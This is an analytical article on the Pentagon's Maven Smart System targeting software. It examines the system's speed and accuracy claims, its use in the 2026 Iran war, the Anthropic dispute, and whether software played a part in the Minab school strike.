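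In Manson's Bloomberg article of February 2024, one officer estimated that he had gone from 30 targets an hour to 80, which cut his time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. This is the only claim about one person's work. The faster pace may do harm if he used to spend the other 75 seconds looking for a second source, but not if he spent them copying coordinates between programs.

The comparison with Iraq has become stronger as people have repeated it. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, could match the "performance" of the 2003 cell for urgent targets, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in US history and had "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. Army Times reported this as the two cells handling the same workload. By 2026, CSET was describing a 20-person team doing what had once required a team of 2,000. But Probasco did not define performance,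 and she did not make clear whether all 2,000 worked in the cell or some supported it. The corps's 20 also had support from the companies, their engineers and the people who labelled the training images. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps had mostly been finding practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used MSS and attended one development exercise in June 2023. This was a sensible way to study how the Army buys software, but it could not establish a hundredfold gain in productivity.

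The 1,000 decisions an hour are a goal, and they include decisions to leave something alone. The Army Times headline referred to 1,000 targets instead. At that rate, a headquarters would finish a decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would handle 50 decisions an hour, fewer than the officer's 80, and have 72 seconds for each. In practice, some of the 20 would be matching weapons to targets or assessing damage. If only five were judging targets, each would have 18 seconds per decision, or nine if two people had to check every target.

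The daily figures are the vaguest. Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 afterwards. The fivefold gain comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had by then taken over much of Maven. "Processed" could mean anything from sorting detections to preparing a target for approval, but it can hardly mean "struck", because strikes also depend on aircraft and munitions. Yet CSIS applies the tenfold gain to strikes, saying that the first day of the 2026 Iran war saw ten times as many as were possible before MSS.

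These numbers can't be checked against each other because they refer to different things: a message, one officer, a whole staff and the capacity of a system. Dividing a day by the number of targets also doesn't show how long anyone looked at each one, because several targets may be in progress at once.

The war in Ukraine offers a rough check on the figure of 1,000 an hour. In 2022, the corps used MSS to find Russian equipment and sent the locations to the Ukrainians. On some days it sent 70, and its record was 267, according to Kraus. The record works out to one every five and a half minutes. A rate of 1,000 an hour, kept up for a full day, would produce 90 times as many. The limit may have been the number of Russian vehicles there were to find, or permission to share their locations, rather than the speed of the software.

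A proper trial would compare two similar staffs, one using MSS and one not, on the same mixture of real targets, decoys and civilian objects, and would measure both their mistakes and the time they took. The Pentagon has not published such a trial.

### Accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures also come from Bloomberg's February 2024 report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. Maven had improved since its early days, when Kraus says its detections were wrong more than half the time, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The summary doesn't give the number of images or the rate of false alarms, so it is hard to say how the software would perform in a headquarters.

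If the 60% means that the software found six in every ten objects, such as tanks, an analyst who checks only its boxes can remove false alarms, such as a box drawn around a barn, but cannot find the tanks it missed. At least 40% of the tanks would remain unfound unless someone also searched the original images.

The software could still be the better choice, because people can't look at everything. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Suppose software searches all the images and finds 60% of the objects, while analysts find 84% of those in the images they have time to view. The software finds more unless the analysts get through at least 71% of the images, which they could not do with Maxar's. This is a strong argument for using MSS to search large areas, but not for using it to decide whether a particular box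 contains an enemy. A false alarm there could kill someone, so a slower, better-informed look may be worth the time.

Newer figures of this kind do not seem to be public. CSIS reports that performance has "improved dramatically" since 2024 "by all accounts", and that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rates for either claim. Its explainer relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, and one of the two writers, Gregory Allen, called Maven's first deployment an incredible success in 2017. CSIS may be right about the improvement, which would be unsurprising after two more years of training data, but readers cannot tell how large it is.

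The 60% was also an average, and the success rate varied widely between places. Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. Soldiers told Probasco that they saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Neither account includes a figure for the drop. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were poorly prepared for snow and tanks, Manson told Bateman, and American staff were soon calling Microsoft and Amazon to have the models retrained overnight.

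## Spread across the military and use in war (2022–2026)

In 2022, while the XVIII Airborne Corps was using MSS to send Ukraine the locations of Russian vehicles, officials in Washington were splitting up Project Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and mapping, took over much of the programme, chiefly the computer vision work. NGA's part became a program of record in 2023, which gave it its own continuing line in the Pentagon's budget. MSS, the software that headquarters used for targeting, was formally still a trial and stayed on money meant for experiments.

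Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg tried to end this arrangement in March 2026 with a memo telling the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September and to move it to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). A program of record is harder to cancel, and it usually has to meet formal requirements and pass tests that an experiment can skip. Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the memo as an instruction. No one seems to have publicly announced since then that either step is complete. Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, was already speaking publicly for MSS by that point, so his office probably had a large part in running it. It is unclear how much of NGA's computer vision work, if any, will also move to CDAO.

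### Money and users

In 2025, the Pentagon raised the most it could spend on Palantir's MSS contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. Google's share of the 2017 contract was $15 million, though the new limit doesn't show how much Palantir has earned. NATO bought its own version of MSS that year for the command that runs its military operations.

MSS had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official whom Harper quotes. Mazol attributed much of the demand to the war with Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened MSS to all its units, including the reserves, on any suitable network, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Until then only certain commands had access, and only on a network for secret data.

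Most of these users probably don't choose targets. Marines, for example, now file routine situation reports through a Maven application instead of by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) describes this wider use. The number of users is good evidence that the military finds MSS convenient, but little evidence of how well it works for targeting.

Growth has also exposed a shortage of computing power. Mazol said the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and he wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones.

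### From Ukraine to Iran

In Ukraine the Americans supplied locations and the Ukrainians decided what to fire at. American forces used the software for their own strikes on 2 February 2024, when they hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Manson that month that computer vision had helped to find the targets and that people had checked its suggestions. Moore was less impressed by software that proposed which weapon to use or what to attack first. In an exercise, that software had often done worse than people.

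The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, was far larger, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that MSS made this opening bombardment possible. Pentagon officials make slightly weaker claims. Terrill cites officials who say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley said it helped the military strike 13,000 in 38 days.

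Central Command, which ran the campaign, has been vaguer. In March its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that commanders were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. His statement left out how many strikes depended on software, and whether the software found the targets or just helped staff assign aircraft to them.

Manson has cautioned that the pace of the strikes need not be due to AI, and the official figures give her some support. If the first day accounted for about 1,000 targets, the next three days averaged about 330 a day and the remaining 34 about 320 a day. The software was presumably just as fast after the first day. The higher initial count may instead reflect preparation, since the military had spent years preparing targets for a war with Iran and could have aircraft and missiles in position before the first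 strike. The later rate is less than a tenth of the 5,000 targets a day that an NGA official said the system could process, so something other than processing speed was probably limiting the number.

MSS could still have made a large difference to the first day. Coordinating 1,000 strikes takes a lot of copying, matching and checking, which is the work the software does best. Its effect depends on how many strikes a similar force could have managed with the older systems, and nobody has published a serious estimate of that.

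By July, Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. This criticizes the people directing the war more than MSS, but it is also relevant to the Army's habit of judging the software by how fast it makes targeting.

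### What language models added

Computer vision handles pictures, but much of what a military knows about a building is in written reports. Palantir therefore added large language models to MSS, including Anthropic's Claude. The models scan documents and summarise the relevant parts, according to Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). An analyst vetting a suspected missile store might get one paragraph summarising hundreds of reports instead of searching them one at a time.

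Officials told Terrill's publication that MSS processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading them all at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so staff can check only a small sample of the summaries against the originals. Language models sometimes invent things, which a careful reader may catch by checking a reference. Omissions are harder to notice, because a summary can look complete even if it leaves out the only report that mentions a clinic.

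In March 2026 Albergotti judged that language models were still a long way from making targeting decisions, and saw no sign that Palantir or the military wanted to remove people from the kill chain altogether. But the same article cites people familiar with Palantir's plans who expect the models to eventually suggest strategies or even make targeting decisions.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that can bar defence contractors from using a company's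 products in Pentagon work.

This created a problem for MSS because Palantir is a defence contractor and its software included Claude. The military went to war using a model whose maker it was trying to exclude. Albergotti still described Claude as part of MSS on 18 March. From May the Pentagon had other suppliers cleared for classified networks, but it is unclear whether Palantir had replaced Claude by the autumn.

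According to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026), a federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal and without basis, and permanently blocked it. The government could appeal the ruling, and the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude even if the designation stays blocked.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented most of what MSS does. If a person approves each strike, a model that summarises reports about the target is not a fully autonomous weapon, however little time that person has to decide. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how Claude had helped select targets in Iran. Google's engineers faced a similar problem in 2018. A written limit on use doesn't solve it unless somebody outside the military can see what the software is doing.

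### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Iranian officials put the dead at more than 175 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). The local prosecutor's final count was 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, Crust News, 2026). Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). The two later counts are close and deserve more weight than the early one. Many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

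The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade. Officers at Central Command set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a New York Times report relayed by Middle East Eye. The agency's database still listed the school as part of the compound. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the intended building, and more accurate weapons would not have helped.

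Early reports mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the compound was probably on a target list that Central Command had built over decades. Military lawyers review that list, and staff would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this account, analysts repeatedly failed to notice that part of the site had become a school. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, reports that an internal American inquiry denied that technology had caused the mistake.

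More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether the military had used MSS to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon has given no clear public answer. O'Connor's statement that MSS made the opening bombardment possible doesn't show whether it identified the school, because the software may have helped to organise a strike on a target that people had chosen years earlier.

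Later reports complicate the case for purely human error. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. O'Connor says press reports also mention ignored warnings. These findings are second-hand, but they date from later in the investigation than Albergotti's account, which appeared less than three weeks after the strike.

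The two accounts can both be right. "Overreliance" describes a human failing, and it could mean several things here. Reviewers may have assumed that the software had already compared the site with recent imagery, trusted a machine-written summary of the target's file, or assumed that somebody had vetted the target because it was on a ranked list. Each would need a different remedy. Without the report, it isn't possible to say which happened, or whether the AI was part of MSS.

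### The official findings

Cooper acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. He called the investigation "complex" because, he said, the school was on an active cruise missile base. That seems to conflict with reports that a wall had long separated the school from the compound. On 24 June Trump still said, "I don't think it was us."

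Crust News cites a July CNN report that the military had never ordered the standard intelligence review. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays the same report but describes the review as delayed. More than two dozen senators demanded the findings in July. By October the investigation had been almost finished for months, and Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

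A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It judged the school "clearly identifiable" and considered the outdated database entry worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the findings as not credible. The same experts also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News.

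Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States had intentionally targeted the building. Officers may have done so without knowing it was a school, believing it was part of the base. But Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent or recklessness. On that view, it matters a good deal whether the military had tools that would have revealed the school.

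### Could the software have caught the error?

A computer vision check probably could have detected the site's new walls and separate entrance, which were visible in satellite images. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the site for such a check, which compares old and new images pixel by pixel, but they did not know whether anyone had requested one. The procedure is weak because it depends on a reviewer first suspecting a problem, and a reviewer with an outdated record has little reason to suspect one.

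The military could instead run such a comparison on every target automatically. The software would mark many sites, because most compounds change in ten years, and a person would still have to find out what had changed at each one. If that took ten minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 targets, the work would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a staff of 20. That seems manageable for targets that had been on a list for years.

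The school would have been easier to identify from text, since it had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings. A language model connected to those sources might well have found it, but one that searched only the military's own files might have repeated the old description. The school would also have lacked the blue box that marks schools and hospitals in MSS if those boxes were based on the faulty database. A basic rule blocking any target whose record was several years old would not have required AI.

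Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. That is plausible for a system set up to look for schools, but MSS is mostly built to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a fixed compound already on the list. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask for features that protect civilians when they buy AI tools, and so don't get them.

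### Palantir's case for protecting civilians

Palantir has begun to sell its software partly as a way to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published on 18 November, two weeks after the midterms, links this new emphasis to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. The timing is some reason to be cautious about the motive, but the argument is reasonable, because a shared map can show every unit the same protected sites, and software can compare far more images and reports than a human staff could.

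Minab is stronger evidence that such checks are needed than that MSS already provides them. The Somali data from Shabibi don't show a benefit either. The checks also depend on people updating lists of protected sites and investigating warnings. Amnesty International USA says that in 2025, the year before the war, Trump and Hegseth "slashed" the Pentagon's programmes for reducing civilian harm.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether an operation using AI got the answer right. Palantir and the Pentagon could make their case much stronger by publishing how often MSS has led staff to drop a target because of the risk to civilians, and how often strikes have killed civilians the system had failed to show.
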